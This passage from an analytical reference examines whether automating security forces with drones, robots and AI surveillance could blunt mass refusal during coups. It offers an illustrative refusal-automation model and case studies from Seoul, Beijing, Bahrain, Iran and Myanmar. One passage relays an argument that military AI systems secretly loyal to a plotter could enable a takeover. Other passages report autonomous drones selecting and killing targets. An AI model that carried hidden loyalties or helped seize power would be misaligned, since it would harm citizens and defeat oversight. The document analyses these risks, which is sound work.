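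The vote itself would have had less effect on an automated cordon. Soldiers began to leave nine minutes after the vote, before Yoon had accepted it. He told one commander to keep going, saying he could declare martial law two or three more times. A human soldier who hears that the Assembly has voted can work out that his orders have become unlawful and that his comrades know it too. An automated cordon would have stayed in place until someone who controlled it gave in.

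### A model of refusal and automation

The following model is this reference's own illustration of how refusal, automation and speed interact. Its numbers are round figures, and no study has measured the quantities they stand for.

Let a ruler's full enforcement capacity equal 1. Machines supply a fraction *a* of it, the automated share, and people supply the rest, 1 − *a*. Let *r* be the fraction of the human part that refuses, whether by shirking, desertion or open mutiny. The capacity the ruler has left is the machines plus the people who still obey:

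*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) = 1 − *r*(1 − *a*)

The ruler also needs a minimum to hold on, the required capacity *R*. He survives while 1 − *r*(1 − *a*) is at least *R*, so resistance succeeds only when

*r* > (1 − *R*)/(1 − *a*)

Suppose *R* is 0.5, so the ruler can manage with half of his full capacity. With no automation, resistance succeeds if just over half of his soldiers and police refuse. If machines supply 20% of his capacity, more than 62.5% of them must refuse. If machines supply 50%, the formula gives 100%, and the ruler still has exactly as much capacity as he needs when every soldier and police officer refuses. Above 50%, refusal by all of them would not bring him down.

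Speed determines how long refusal takes to reach the level the formula gives. Suppose 1% refuse at the start and the number doubles every *d* hours, as frightened people gain courage from seeing others refuse. Refusal then reaches a level *r* after *d* × log₂(*r*/0.01) hours.

| Automated share (*a*) | Refusal to exceed (*R* = 0.5) | Hours, doubling every 3 hours | Hours, doubling every 1.5 hours |
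|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 16.9 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 62.5% | 17.9 | 8.9 |
| 40% | 83.3% | 19.1 | 9.6 |
| 50% or more | No level is enough | Never | Never |

If resistance doubles twice as fast, it reaches the necessary level of refusal in half the time at any automated share below 50%. The time saved rises slightly as the automated share grows, from 8.5 to 9.6 hours. At 50%, faster growth saves no time, because no level of refusal is enough.

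Automation can approach that limit with little warning. Raising it from 0% to 40% adds only about two hours to the time the slower movement needs, because going from 50% refusal to 100% takes a single doubling. A government could automate 40% of its enforcement, survive or lose a crisis much as it would have before, and conclude that automation had changed little.

The flatness depends on refusal continuing to double until nobody is left to refuse. Real defections probably slow down as they reach the most loyal units. If refusal follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve with the same early doubling time of three hours, it takes 19.9 hours to reach the required level with no automation, 22.1 hours at 20% and 26.9 hours at 40%. At 49% it takes almost 37 hours, compared with fewer than 20 under steady doubling. Resistance would then become steadily harder before becoming impossible at 50%, a limit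 that is the same in both versions because it depends only on *R*.

Hours matter because the ruler is consolidating power while resistance spreads. Suppose it takes him 18 hours to imprison his opponents and stop officers from wavering. A movement whose refusals double every three hours has reached 64% by then, which is enough to win if up to about 22% of enforcement is automated. A movement that doubles every hour and a half has reached everyone, and wins at any automated share below 50%. Speed therefore decides the outcome only between 22% and 50%, since both movements win below that range and both lose at 50% or above. If the ruler needs only 12 hours, the slower movement has reached 16% and loses even against an entirely human force, so speed decides the outcome at any automated share below 50%.

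Preparation can partly substitute for speed. Each doubling of the share who refuse at the outset saves one doubling time, so a movement that starts with 8% instead of 1% saves nine hours at the slower pace. It therefore helps a good deal if officers have already agreed among themselves what they would do if someone ordered them into parliament.

The model fits Seoul badly if applied literally. For refusal to grow from 1% to 50% in the 155 minutes before the vote, it would have had to double every 27 minutes, and nothing suggests that half of South Korea's forces had refused by 01:02. Most were never asked to do anything. The outcome depended on how a few hundred soldiers at one building behaved, and many of them were reluctant from the moment they learned their mission. Refusal there probably started far above 1%, and Yoon needed much less than half of the army.

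### When people stop the machines

The model so far treats the automated share as beyond anyone's reach. But people operate, repair and supply machines, and some of them may refuse too. Let *q* be the fraction of the automated capacity that they put out of use. The ruler then holds while

*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) ≥ *R*

Suppose the automated share is 60%, well past the limit, and *R* is still 0.5. If every soldier and policeman obeys, the people who run the machines would have to stop more than 83% of the machines to bring the ruler down. That figure falls to 50% if half of the soldiers and police refuse, and to 23% if 90% refuse.

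So fast refusal in the streets can still help beyond the limit, as long as somebody else is stopping machines. A policeman who stays in his van reduces the ruler's strength at once, whereas a mechanic who stops servicing drones may have no effect until they begin to fail. If the refusal in the streets collapses after two days and the machines start breaking down after ten, the ruler never faces both at once, and the opportunity created by quick mobilization is wasted.

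The fraction *q* may also change in jumps. If a thousand machines depend on one control network, the few people who run it could move *q* from zero to one in an evening. If they decided not to, the refusal of many scattered technicians might barely matter.

### What the model leaves out

Taking power can require much less force than governing. Davidson's tenth of an army can be enough for a takeover if nobody opposes it, which in the model means an *R* of about 0.1 on the first night. Resistance would then need more than 90% of an entirely human force to refuse, and an automated share of 10% would be enough for the ruler even if every human refused. Davidson likewise argues that if 10% of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. Neutral machines would protect a parliament only if,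 as in Seoul, the plotter still needed them to act.

Governing takes more people's cooperation than seizing power does. Davidson recalls that soldiers who had seized power in Ghana faced such wide discontent that they gave it back to a more democratic government. If *R* rises from 0.1 in the first week to 0.5 over the following months, a movement that was too slow on the first night has another chance later. Speed in the first hours would then matter less than the model suggests, and the ability to keep resisting would matter more. If AI replaced the people whose cooperation governing requires, the movement would lose that second chance too.

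Crowds can also raise *R*. Holding an empty square takes a few patrols, while holding it against 100,000 people takes many more, and so does policing ten cities at once. With an automated share of 50%, even total refusal by the human forces fails when *R* is 0.5, but refusal by just over 80% of them is enough when *R* is 0.6. A large protest can therefore matter even if it persuades no soldiers, because it may stretch the ruler's machines until he needs people again. In Seoul the crowd was there within about an hour, before Yoon could send reinforcements. But machines that can easily disperse crowds would keep *R* low, so this effect depends on what the machines can do to a crowd and what the ruler is willing to let them do.

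Capacities also do not simply add up. Suppose that cameras find every opponent, police officers make every arrest, and each task counts as half of enforcement. The automated share is then 50%, and under the formula no refusal can help. But if every officer refuses, nobody is arrested, however good the cameras are. When machines and people do different jobs that depend on each other, refusal remains effective far beyond the model's limit. It stops being effective when the machines can do the same jobs as the people who refuse.

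Machines can also make refusal less likely. Software that tracks where each patrol goes would catch the troops who stopped for noodles. If troops expect to be caught shirking, fewer will start and others will copy them more slowly, so automation lowers *r* as well as raising *a*. That would lower the share at which fast resistance stops helping in practice, even though the formula puts the limit at *R*.

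### Whether AI speeds up the opposition

AI might help refusal spread faster, but so far organizers have offered claims without measurements. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) summarizes a December 2025 workshop of scholars, activists and technologists. Participants thought AI could help movements analyze large amounts of information, automate repetitive work, run outreach and rehearse an opponent's likely moves. Some had used chatbots to follow up with supporters, and were surprised that many responded well even when they knew they were talking to a machine. None of this shows that AI helped a movement bring out crowds or win over soldiers faster. Participants also thought that authoritarian governments had adopted AI earlier and were already benefiting from it. A ruler who shuts down the internet can also cut off cloud-based tools when a movement needs them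 most. The group planned a rigorous evaluation of the most promising tools for the fall and winter of 2026. To be relevant to coups, the evaluation would have to measure the hours between a call for help and the arrival of a crowd, and compare them with what Lee achieved in Seoul with a livestream from his car.

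## How much of enforcement can be automated today

The model treats enforcement capacity as one quantity, but enforcement consists of several jobs, and machines are much better at some than at others. A ruler who faces resistance has to find the organizers, identify the people who turn out, prevent gatherings, disperse crowds, make arrests, keep prisoners and hold buildings. Some rulers also kill people who resist. Most of the evidence about machines that use force comes from the war in Ukraine, where a shortage of soldiers has pushed the army to try almost anything that reduces the need for them. Evidence from protests comes mostly from news reports, which seldom include the number of people needed to run a drone.

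### Remote control, supervision and autonomy

A remote-controlled machine acts only when a person steers it or fires its weapon. A machine with supervised autonomy moves, watches or aims by itself, but a person chooses the target or can call off the attack. A fully autonomous weapon picks and attacks a target with nobody involved after launch. Only full autonomy counts toward the automated share in the model, because the other two still need somebody's consent at the moment of action.

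Ukraine's ground robots have moved from remote control towards human supervision. Ukrainian troops steered ground robots by hand in an attack near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. By February 2026, some units had gun turrets that scanned a set sector, tracked anything that moved or gave off heat, and alerted an operator, who decided whether to fire (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026).

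Russia has probably gone further with its V2U attack drone. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run AI software but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone. V2Us have also flown by themselves where jamming blocked outside signals, chosen their own targets and used visual markings to act as a group. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. CSIS calls this functional independence at the front but stops short of calling it comprehensive autonomy. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, also from CSIS, describes full autonomy as still an aspiration for Ukraine's own forces, with people keeping control of decisions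 to attack.

A remote operator can refuse an order just as a soldier can, but the ruler needs fewer operators and can put them far from the crowd. The US Air Force normally keeps the crews of its MQ-9 Reaper drones in the continental United States while the aircraft fly abroad, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper*. Demonstrators cannot talk to a pilot on another continent or recognize him as a neighbor. Distance alone doesn't determine how he will behave, since he may see on his screen what an artilleryman never sees. Police operators usually stand closer. When police in Chandigarh, India, flew a tear-gas drone over a march in August 2026, the operator stood back from the crowd but had a clear view of it, according to Hindustan Times' *Faced with swords, Chandigarh police use drones to drop tear gas shells*. A senior officer said that police could turn the drone back if they thought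 it might harm civilians, and an operator who disliked his orders could also turn it back.

### How many people stand behind each machine

Drones still take many people to run. Even the smallest can need up to six to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (The Straits Times, first published by The Economist). One operator can now control up to three Reapers, according to *MQ-9 Reaper* (Air & Space Forces Magazine). Ukrainian units have raised the number of drones per operator further. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a unit, Lasar's Group, that uses one pilot for a whole raid to save manpower. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes cargo flights in which the operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the drones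 fly there without GPS. The operator takes manual control only in the last minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

Other claims come from the drone makers themselves. The Israeli firm Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one person controlling several drones (Aviation Week, *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*), and the Ukrainian company Swarmer says it has tested swarms of up to 25.

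| Machines | People at the controls | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones in Ukraine | Up to six per drone, including maintenance | Used in the field |
| MQ-9 Reaper, US Air Force | One for up to three aircraft | In service |
| Tear-gas drone, Chandigarh police | One for one drone | Used at a protest |
| Swarmer, one scout and two bombers | One for three drones | Used in the field |
| Lasar's Group bombers | One for five drones | Used in the field, by press report |
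| Ukrainian cargo drones | One for a group of unstated size | Used in the field |
| Aeronautics drones | One for several drones | Demonstrated, by the maker's account |
| Swarmer, up to 25 drones | Not stated | Tested, by the maker's account |
| The Fourth Law's planned autonomous drones | Very few for very many drones | Advertised |
| V2U, Russia | None after launch | Probably used in the field |

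The figure of six people per drone includes maintenance, while the other rows cover only the people at the controls, so moving to one pilot for five drones cuts staffing by much less than a factor of thirty. An observer in Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering* stresses how many operators a robot assault needs behind the scenes. Such assaults appeal to the Ukrainians because fewer soldiers die, even if the army needs just as many.

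Still, a ruler gains a good deal when each operator does more. Suppose every willing operator can run machines that do the work of *k* ordinary enforcers, and the ruler has machines for anyone who will use them. He then needs only *R*/*k* of his original force to obey, and resistance succeeds only when

*r* > 1 − *R*/*k*

If the ruler needs half of his full capacity, resistance has to win over slightly more than half of the force when *k* is 1, more than 83% when *k* is 3, 90% when *k* is 5 and 98% when *k* is 25. Enough refusal can stop him in each case, but not once fully autonomous machines supply half of his capacity. At *k* = 25, he needs only one person in fifty to stay loyal, and he can look for these people before the crisis. These figures overstate the ruler's advantage, because a drone rarely does everything a policeman does.

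A small group of operators can also be a chokepoint if they are hard to replace. Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020) reported that the US Air Force met its target for bringing in drone pilots in only one year between fiscal 2015 and 2019, and never met it for sensor operators. Autonomy weakens this chokepoint even when a person stays in control. CSIS found that Ukrainian soldiers needed between 30 minutes and a day of training on autonomous systems for tasks that had once taken extensive flight hours. If a ruler's pilots refused orders, loyal bodyguards could be trained to replace them within about a day, at least for small drones.

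### Finding and identifying opponents

Software has already taken over much of the labor of finding people. Griselda, a Ukrainian platform, processes intercepted Russian communications and military group chats. Its founder told CSIS that it replaces 99% of the human work of transcribing and interpreting them, a figure nobody has independently verified. If that figure is roughly right, a security service that once needed 1,000 people to listen to its opponents might need ten. Cevallos (2025), in *How Autocrats Weaponize AI*, reports that the Egyptian government uses AI to track keywords, hashtags and online activity so it can predict protests and suppress them early.

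Facial recognition can also identify protesters. In Moscow in 2021, the authorities reportedly used the city's facial-recognition network to track and detain people who had joined protests against Vladimir Putin. In Hong Kong in 2019, demonstrators wore masks, raised umbrellas and shone lasers at cameras, but some were still reportedly arrested after AI-assisted identification. Both examples come from Cevallos, who works for an organization that trains activists. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, a Georgetown student-journal article, claims that American tools such as Clearview AI and Mobile Fortify have helped to identify and punish protesters, but it describes no particular case.

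People often remain in these systems as reviewers, but their review may be a weak check. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries, using audits, procurement notices and press investigations. The systems include Sfera, a Russian surveillance system, the Chinese policing platform IJOP, Israel's Lavender and Britain's facial-recognition vans. The paper found that authoritarian uses were easier partly because users complied so weakly with oversight procedures that the human check had no effect. An analyst who approves whatever the software suggests could in principle refuse, but a ruler has little reason to fear that he will.

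Finding and identifying people is therefore the part of enforcement closest to the model's limit. On the night of Yoon's attempted self-coup, the police chief ignored a request to track politicians' locations. That would have made no difference if counterintelligence officers could have looked up the locations themselves, but they would still have needed people to go there. Software can punish someone without sending anyone only when the punishment is something like a fine or a frozen account.

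### Stopping a crowd before it forms

Surveillance can matter most before a protest begins. If a ruler detains or frightens the organizers first, no crowd confronts the soldiers, and they never get an order to fire that they could refuse. Sania and colleagues call such early coercion anticipatory repression. Fast mobilization works by making soldiers choose whether to obey, so anticipatory repression can defeat it even when no soldiers have been replaced by robots.

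Detaining a small number of people early can delay a much larger crowd. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 committed people answer a call at once and the crowd doubles every half hour, reaching 4,000, the highest estimate for Seoul, after an hour. If the police have detained 900 of the 1,000 that afternoon, the remaining 100 need about two hours and 40 minutes to reach the same size. If the call were Lee Jae Myung's livestream at 22:50, the larger group would have reached 4,000 by 23:50, about when the helicopters landed, and the smaller one at 01:30, almost half an hour after the Assembly voted.

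Officers still have to detain the 900, and they could refuse. But they meet their targets one at a time, at home, with no crowd to make them hesitate and no colleagues watching for a signal to refuse. A few trusted units could make the arrests over several days. Where people stay at home because they expect the cameras to recognize them, even those units have little to do.

The evidence that surveillance reduces protest is weaker than confident claims about it suggest. Cevallos says that the chilling effect of these technologies cannot be overstated, but does not measure it. Sania and colleagues studied how governments build and run surveillance systems, not how much protest those systems prevent. The most direct measurement is in *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues matched Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with records of local unrest. Local governments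 bought more of the technology after unrest, and larger purchases reduced later unrest. Because the study measures purchases, it cannot separate the effect of arrests from the effect of fear. It also covers local unrest in a stable state, and people trying to stop a coup may accept more risk than people protesting about wages or land.

Surveillance does not always prevent large protests either. Thaler's *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment* (2026) lists Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Madagascar as countries where youth-led movements recently toppled governments. People there organized through digital tools and personal networks despite state surveillance, and Nepalis chose an interim prime minister in a Discord poll. Deutschlandfunk's *Jugendbewegung in Indien* (2026) reports that thousands of followers of an Indian youth movement gathered in New Delhi in July 2026 despite a ban.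 These cases show that modern states cannot always stop crowds from forming, but not how often they succeed, because prevented protests usually go unrecorded.

Albania shows how hard it is to isolate the technology's effect. In late October 2026, after months of demonstrations against Prime Minister Edi Rama, the government introduced fines of up to 500,000 lek (about $6,100) for violence, looting or hiding one's identity at a protest. Police also gained the power to temporarily restrict gatherings near public institutions. Protests have drawn fewer people since, according to Sky News Arabia's *فيديو لـ"مسيّرات الغاز".. أسلوب جديد لمواجهة المحتجين*. A rule against masks makes cameras more useful, but the smaller crowds may be due as much to the size of the fines, the weather or exhaustion. Preventing gatherings can come close to the model's limit, but only where opponents are few enough to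 identify and the ruler starts early. After a surprise declaration on television, he has little time to learn who will resist.

### Dispersing crowds

Police have begun to use machines against crowds, though mostly as an addition to officers. At the Chandigarh march, protesters, some carrying swords, used tractors to pull away parts of a three-layer barricade. Police then sent up a drone with a tear-gas shell in a clamp. An officer pulls the pin before takeoff, and the shell bursts about four seconds after the clamp opens. A second drone watched the crowd and a third broadcast announcements, which police used to negotiate. But officers threw most of the day's 100 shells by hand, and stones injured at least eight of them.

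The drone can carry 7 to 8 kilograms and a shell weighs about 200 grams, so by weight alone it could lift at least 35 shells. If police fitted enough clamps, three flights could deliver as much gas as all the officers and drones together used that day. Machines could therefore take over delivering gas sooner than any other part of crowd control. People would still have to load the shells, fly the drones and replace the barricades.

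In Tirana on 28 November 2026, Albanian police apparently used drones to release tear gas over thousands of people demanding Rama's resignation. Protesters brought down at least one drone and smashed it in the street, according to Kosmo's *Polizei setzt Tränengas-Drohnen ein* (2026). UNN's *In Albania, security forces used drones to drop tear gas grenades* (2026) noted that the evidence was social media video, with no official confirmation. Police also used water cannon and rubber bullets that day, so here too the drones operated alongside a large human force.

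If one operator could keep gas over a square all night, a large protest would do less to stretch the ruler's forces. Nothing in Chandigarh or Tirana came near that, and dispersal was still far from it in 2026, but the technical obstacles are fairly small. Continuous gassing would take several drones, spare batteries and a government willing to use them. Police have little experience of how crowds would respond, apart from one case in which a drone was smashed.

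### Arresting and detaining

People still carry out arrests. TAG24's *No Kings protesters in LA attacked and gassed by police* reports, citing the local station KTLA, that lines of officers and mounted police made about 150 arrests at a protest in Los Angeles in March 2026. In New Delhi that July, officers surrounded the protest camp, used tear gas and batons on people who tried to march, and briefly detained the movement's founder. Officers had to reach him and take hold of him to do this, which gave each officer involved a chance to act slowly.

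Armies that rely heavily on drones still use soldiers to make arrests. Israel's remotely piloted aircraft carried out about 30 strikes in Gaza, the West Bank and Lebanon in one week of 2026. Around the same time, they also accompanied an arrest in Gaza, according to Ynet's *Israel’s drone force goes deep into Iran after years in the shadows*. The aircraft could presumably watch the man and warn the soldiers, but soldiers had to take him away.

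Machines can take prisoners only by threatening to kill people who do not surrender. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only ground robots and drones, and that the soldiers in it had surrendered. A captured Russian quoted by CSIS saw only drones on the battlefield, and met Ukrainian soldiers when he surrendered. The drones could make him walk in a certain direction, but people had to take him into custody. A demonstrator might also walk where an armed drone directed him. But thousands of demonstrators could scatter, and the operator would then have to shoot or let them go.

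Detention is further from automation than arrest because it goes on for longer. Cameras and electronic locks can reduce the number of guards, but prisoners need food, medicine and transport every day, and someone has to go in when they fight, fall ill or refuse to leave a cell. A government that detains 10,000 people in a week needs thousands of cooperative staff for months. If it cannot find them, it has to release prisoners or treat them in ways worse than detention.

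### Holding buildings

Ukrainian officers claim that in late 2025 one ground robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldier beside it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, an operator controlled it remotely, and it went in for maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. Small Wars Journal reports that such robots cost between $10,000 and $30,000. Its article on the mission cautions that limited batteries and ammunition make them less practical, and that their operators are harder to train than drone pilots.

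Ukraine is rapidly adding ground robots, mostly for missions other than combat. Industry delivered 15,000 to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, and Zelensky ordered at least 50,000 for 2026, according to Asia Times. The Insider cites a Ukrainian officer who puts logistics and evacuation at 47% of the robots' missions and engineering work at around 25%, which leaves about 28% for combat and special tasks. War on the Rocks reports that robots handle up to 90% of deliveries in one regiment, and that the fleet still needs people, though fewer of them within range of enemy fire.

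*Ukraine's land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia*, in The Independent, reports that a robot unit commander in the 3rd Assault Brigade said the brigade wanted to replace around 30% of its infantry with ground robots. A person decides when these robots fire, so the plan would reduce the number of soldiers needed in the trenches but leave the share of automated enforcement, as the model defines it, close to zero. If the robots fired on their own, the share would be 0.3, and resistance to a ruler who needed half of his capacity would have to win over more than 71% of the remaining people.

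Holding a parliament is also harder to automate than holding a trench. A robot in a trench can treat anyone who approaches as an enemy, but guards at a parliament have to let some people through, stop others, open doors, climb stairs and search rooms. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that robots struggle with such ground because finding a way through a complex three-dimensional space takes enormous processing power. Carrying that power on board makes a robot more expensive, and getting it from elsewhere requires a radio link that an enemy can attack. The link is less of a problem for a ruler at home, who may control the networks, but he still has no robot that could have broken into the barricaded chamber in Seoul and cleared it.

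Keeping people out of a building is therefore closer to being automated than removing them from one. A few turrets and drones could keep people away from an empty election office if the ruler accepted that the machines might shoot someone. But he would still need people to remove 190 lawmakers who were already inside a building.

### Why machines may kill before they can arrest

Killing a person is easier to automate than arresting one. A machine that kills only has to reach its target, while one that arrests has to take hold of someone who resists, keep him alive, bring him through a crowd and hand him over. Engineers have used cheap parts to solve much of the problem of reaching a target. CSIS found that steering software for the last stretch of a small drone's flight raises the hit rate from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a module for this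 that costs between $50 and $100, but nothing sold at that price can handcuff a person.

War also leads governments to fund machines that kill people rather than machines that arrest them. Jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, so a drone that can finish an attack without its pilot is more useful in war. Police facing unarmed crowds don't have this problem and can keep using remote control. If protesters learned to jam police drones, police would have the same reason to want drones that need no link.

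Reports of fully autonomous killing are accumulating, though most come from one side of the war in Ukraine. The New York Times reported in August 2026 that a Russian Molniya drone with no radio antenna had chosen its own final target and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. That account, relayed in TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*, relies on Ukrainian investigators. Small Wars Journal describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a mode called "Terminator" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 without human oversight.

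Larger groups of autonomous weapons are not yet ready. The head of Ukraine's defense AI center said swarms were still being tested, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). Swarmer's chief executive said nobody could yet trust the software to judge whether a target mattered. Ukrainian analysts cited by The Straits Times expect mature swarms of tens of drones in two or three years.

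Killing is thus near the model's limit when a ruler doesn't care much whom he kills, and considerably further from it when he does. Ukraine has kept people in control of its weapons partly because the machines' poor judgment could get Ukrainians killed. Ukrainska Pravda reports that operators control the turrets' fire to avoid hitting their own side. A ruler whose police are mixed in with the crowd has the same reason for caution, but it weakens as he pulls them off the street. Replacing police with remote-controlled machines would therefore also remove one practical reason not to let those machines fire by themselves.

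This order of development means a ruler can find and kill people with machines but still needs officers for the ordinary work of repression, in which most opponents are taken into custody alive. If the officers refuse, he can give way or use the machines that kill, which risks a backfire among the officials and soldiers he still depends on. A threat may be enough, since an armed drone over a square might empty it without firing. But if the crowd stays, he has to either give way or kill people. No machine available in 2026 could have dragged the lawmakers out of the chamber in Seoul for Yoon, though he would have needed his soldiers less if he had been willing to have the lawmakers killed.

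## What fast resistance achieved where the forces obeyed

No ruler has yet used a fully automated force against a mass protest, but many have looked for human forces that would not refuse orders. Some bring in troops from distant provinces or hire foreigners, and others build a second army to watch the first. Where such forces obeyed, fast resistance had to work without troops refusing orders, much as it would against machines.

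Nennstiel (2025), in *Interacting with Security Forces*, reviews research on disobedience for people who plan unarmed defense, and explains why these methods tend to work. Soldiers from a remote region or another country have no friends or relatives in the crowd, so protesters can't reach them through personal ties. If a ruler fills the forces with one ethnic group and the opposition comes mostly from another, soldiers tend to see the protest as a threat to themselves. A soldier from the ruler's group also knows that everybody assumes he is loyal, which gives him more reason to be. Money and promotions are less dependable because some soldiers always get less than they think they deserve. Citizenship for foreign recruits and their families avoids this problem because all of them can receive it.

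Training also makes refusal rarer. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* (Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin, 2021) cites a study that found only a quarter of US soldiers on the front line against Germany fired their rifles. The army then developed new training methods, and by the Vietnam War 90% fired. Historians have since questioned the first figure, but armies do drill soldiers to fire without thinking.

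### Beijing, 1989

Students began to gather in Tiananmen Square in mid-April 1989, after the death of the reformist leader Hu Yaobang, and on 17 May about a million people marched in Beijing. When the Chinese leadership ordered the army into the city, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, declined to lead his men there, but his refusal did not stop the deployment. The government declared martial law on 20 May. Residents surrounded the first convoys so quickly that the troops could not reach the center and had to pull back.

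Over the next two weeks the leadership brought in units from several military regions and kept the soldiers in camps where they heard only the official account of the protests. On the night of 3 June these troops shot their way to the square. The 38th Army joined them under other officers, and Xu went to prison. The government put the dead at two to three hundred, including soldiers, while outside estimates run from several hundred to several thousand.

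Fast resistance by unarmed people therefore stopped an army for two weeks. But the leadership made better use of the delay than the protesters did, because it had many other armies to choose from and time to keep their soldiers away from anyone who might change their minds.

### Bahrain, 2011

Bahrain's uprising grew faster and, relative to the country's population, much larger. It began on 14 February 2011, three days after Egypt's president resigned. Police killed four people when they cleared the Pearl Roundabout in the capital on 17 February, but the government pulled its forces back two days later and the crowd returned. On 22 February more than 100,000 people marched, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens.

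Most of the protesters were Shia, like most citizens, while the ruling family is Sunni. The family had largely kept Shia out of the army and the police, recruited Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan, Syria and Yemen, and given many of them citizenship. On 14 March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police officers from the United Arab Emirates arrived, mostly to guard important sites, which freed Bahraini forces for the streets. Two days later Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout for good.

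A commission of inquiry appointed by the king counted 35 deaths up to mid-April. It also found that the authorities had arrested nearly 3,000 people and tortured detainees, and that public and private employers had dismissed more than 4,000 workers. The protesters won offers of talks while they held the roundabout. After losing it, they won the inquiry and the reinstatement of many dismissed workers, but no change in who governed. The death toll was low compared with Beijing's, so a force that does not waver can defeat a very large movement mainly through arrests and dismissals. Machines in 2026 are bad at making arrests, so a ruler who wanted to repeat Bahrain's method would still need thousands of people like the recruits it used.

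### Iran, winter 2025–26

The crackdown in Iran in the winter of 2025–26 defended the Islamic Republic, which had been in power since 1979, so the soldiers had no new ruler to judge. It is still relevant to seizures of power because the protests spread quickly and the forces obeyed on a scale with few modern parallels.

Merchants in Tehran closed their shops on 28 December 2025 as the currency collapsed. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) collects outside monitors' counts of the protests that followed. Two US research groups recorded 31 protests on 31 December and 70 on 2 January. Their 9 January update listed 116, including 20 with more than 1,000 participants. By late January the human rights agency HRANA had counted 656 gatherings in 201 towns and cities across all 31 provinces.

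Iran relies on a parallel guard. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps has 125,000 members, and its volunteer militia, the Basij, has 90,000 members and hundreds of thousands of reservists, according to The Irish Times (2026). Conscripts in the regular army and the police outnumber them, and the police showed signs of defection during the protests, according to *Why the Iranian Protests Didn’t Topple the Regime (Yet)* (2026) in The SAIS Observer, a student publication. Research reviewed by Nennstiel suggests that conscripts are more willing than professionals to refuse orders. But authoritarian governments can enforce loyalty among men who have no choice about serving, as Good Authority's *Why Iran’s conscript army didn’t side with protesters* (2026) points out.

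The Guards are one means of enforcing it. Iran International, a London-based news outlet, explains that regular troops who changed sides would probably still have had to fight them. A commander would have needed to believe that he could win that fight and survive the fall of the Islamic Republic. *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, from the British defense institute RUSI, found few credible signs of high-level defections and little evidence that the authorities had needed to use elite units extensively.

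By 7 January more than 40 people had reportedly died, and UN investigators soon heard credible reports of orders for a "decisive" crackdown without restraint, according to UN News (2026). On the evening of 8 January the government cut the internet and telephone lines. The Wall Street Journal's *The 48 Hours When Iran’s Future Hung in the Balance* reports that forces in cities across the country opened fire at about the same time, using snipers in high buildings and, in some places, heavy machine guns.

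Asharq Al-Awsat's *أكثر من 4200 قتيل في قمع احتجاجات يناير بإيران* reports that Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, has identified more than 4,200 people killed in the suppression of Iran's January protests. Of those whose date of death the group could establish, 3,356, or about 91%, died on 8 or 9 January. The government gives a total of 3,117 deaths. HRANA had confirmed 6,221 by late January, including 214 members of government-affiliated forces, and was investigating 17,091 more. The monitors recorded no protests on 14 January and only one, in the city of Zahedan, in the next two weeks.

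Nennstiel advises movements facing units they can't win over to spread out until the ruler has to call on less loyal forces, since such units are usually small. Iran's movement did this, whether or not anyone planned it, and it didn't work. The Guards and Basij volunteers together number 215,000, or just over 1,000 for each of the 201 towns and cities, without counting reservists or police. Many of the Guards have other duties, so fewer were available, but there were enough. Spreading out would have strained a ruler who had to hold every square day after day, but two nights of shooting frightened most people off the streets, and after that the authorities needed only patrols and checkpoints.

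Some Iranians then protested from their windows. The British bulletin cites a CNN report on a video that the Iranian police distributed. In the video, a drone operator looks into apartments for people chanting against the supreme leader. Officials then mark the buildings with warning stickers and arrest some of the residents. One drone could search a whole street, but the police still sent people to the buildings.

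### Myanmar after February 2021

Myanmar's army took power on 1 February 2021, a few hours before a newly elected parliament was due to meet. It detained the country's civilian leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party had won the election by a landslide. Two days later, doctors and nurses at dozens of hospitals stopped work, and teachers, railway staff, bank employees and ministry officials soon joined their Civil Disobedience Movement. Tens of thousands marched that weekend in Yangon, the largest city. On 22 February a general strike brought out crowds across the country, by some estimates in the millions.

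Few armies are better insulated from the public. Soldiers live with their families in closed compounds that have their own schools and clinics, and the army's companies pay dividends to officers. Many units had spent years fighting ethnic minorities in the borderlands. A soldier who deserts leaves his family under his commanders' control unless he can get them out too. Resistance supporters contacted low- and mid-ranking soldiers through encrypted messages, as Nennstiel notes, and used the same channels to help people who wanted to leave. Several thousand soldiers and police left in the first two years, nearly all as individuals, and no large unit changed sides.

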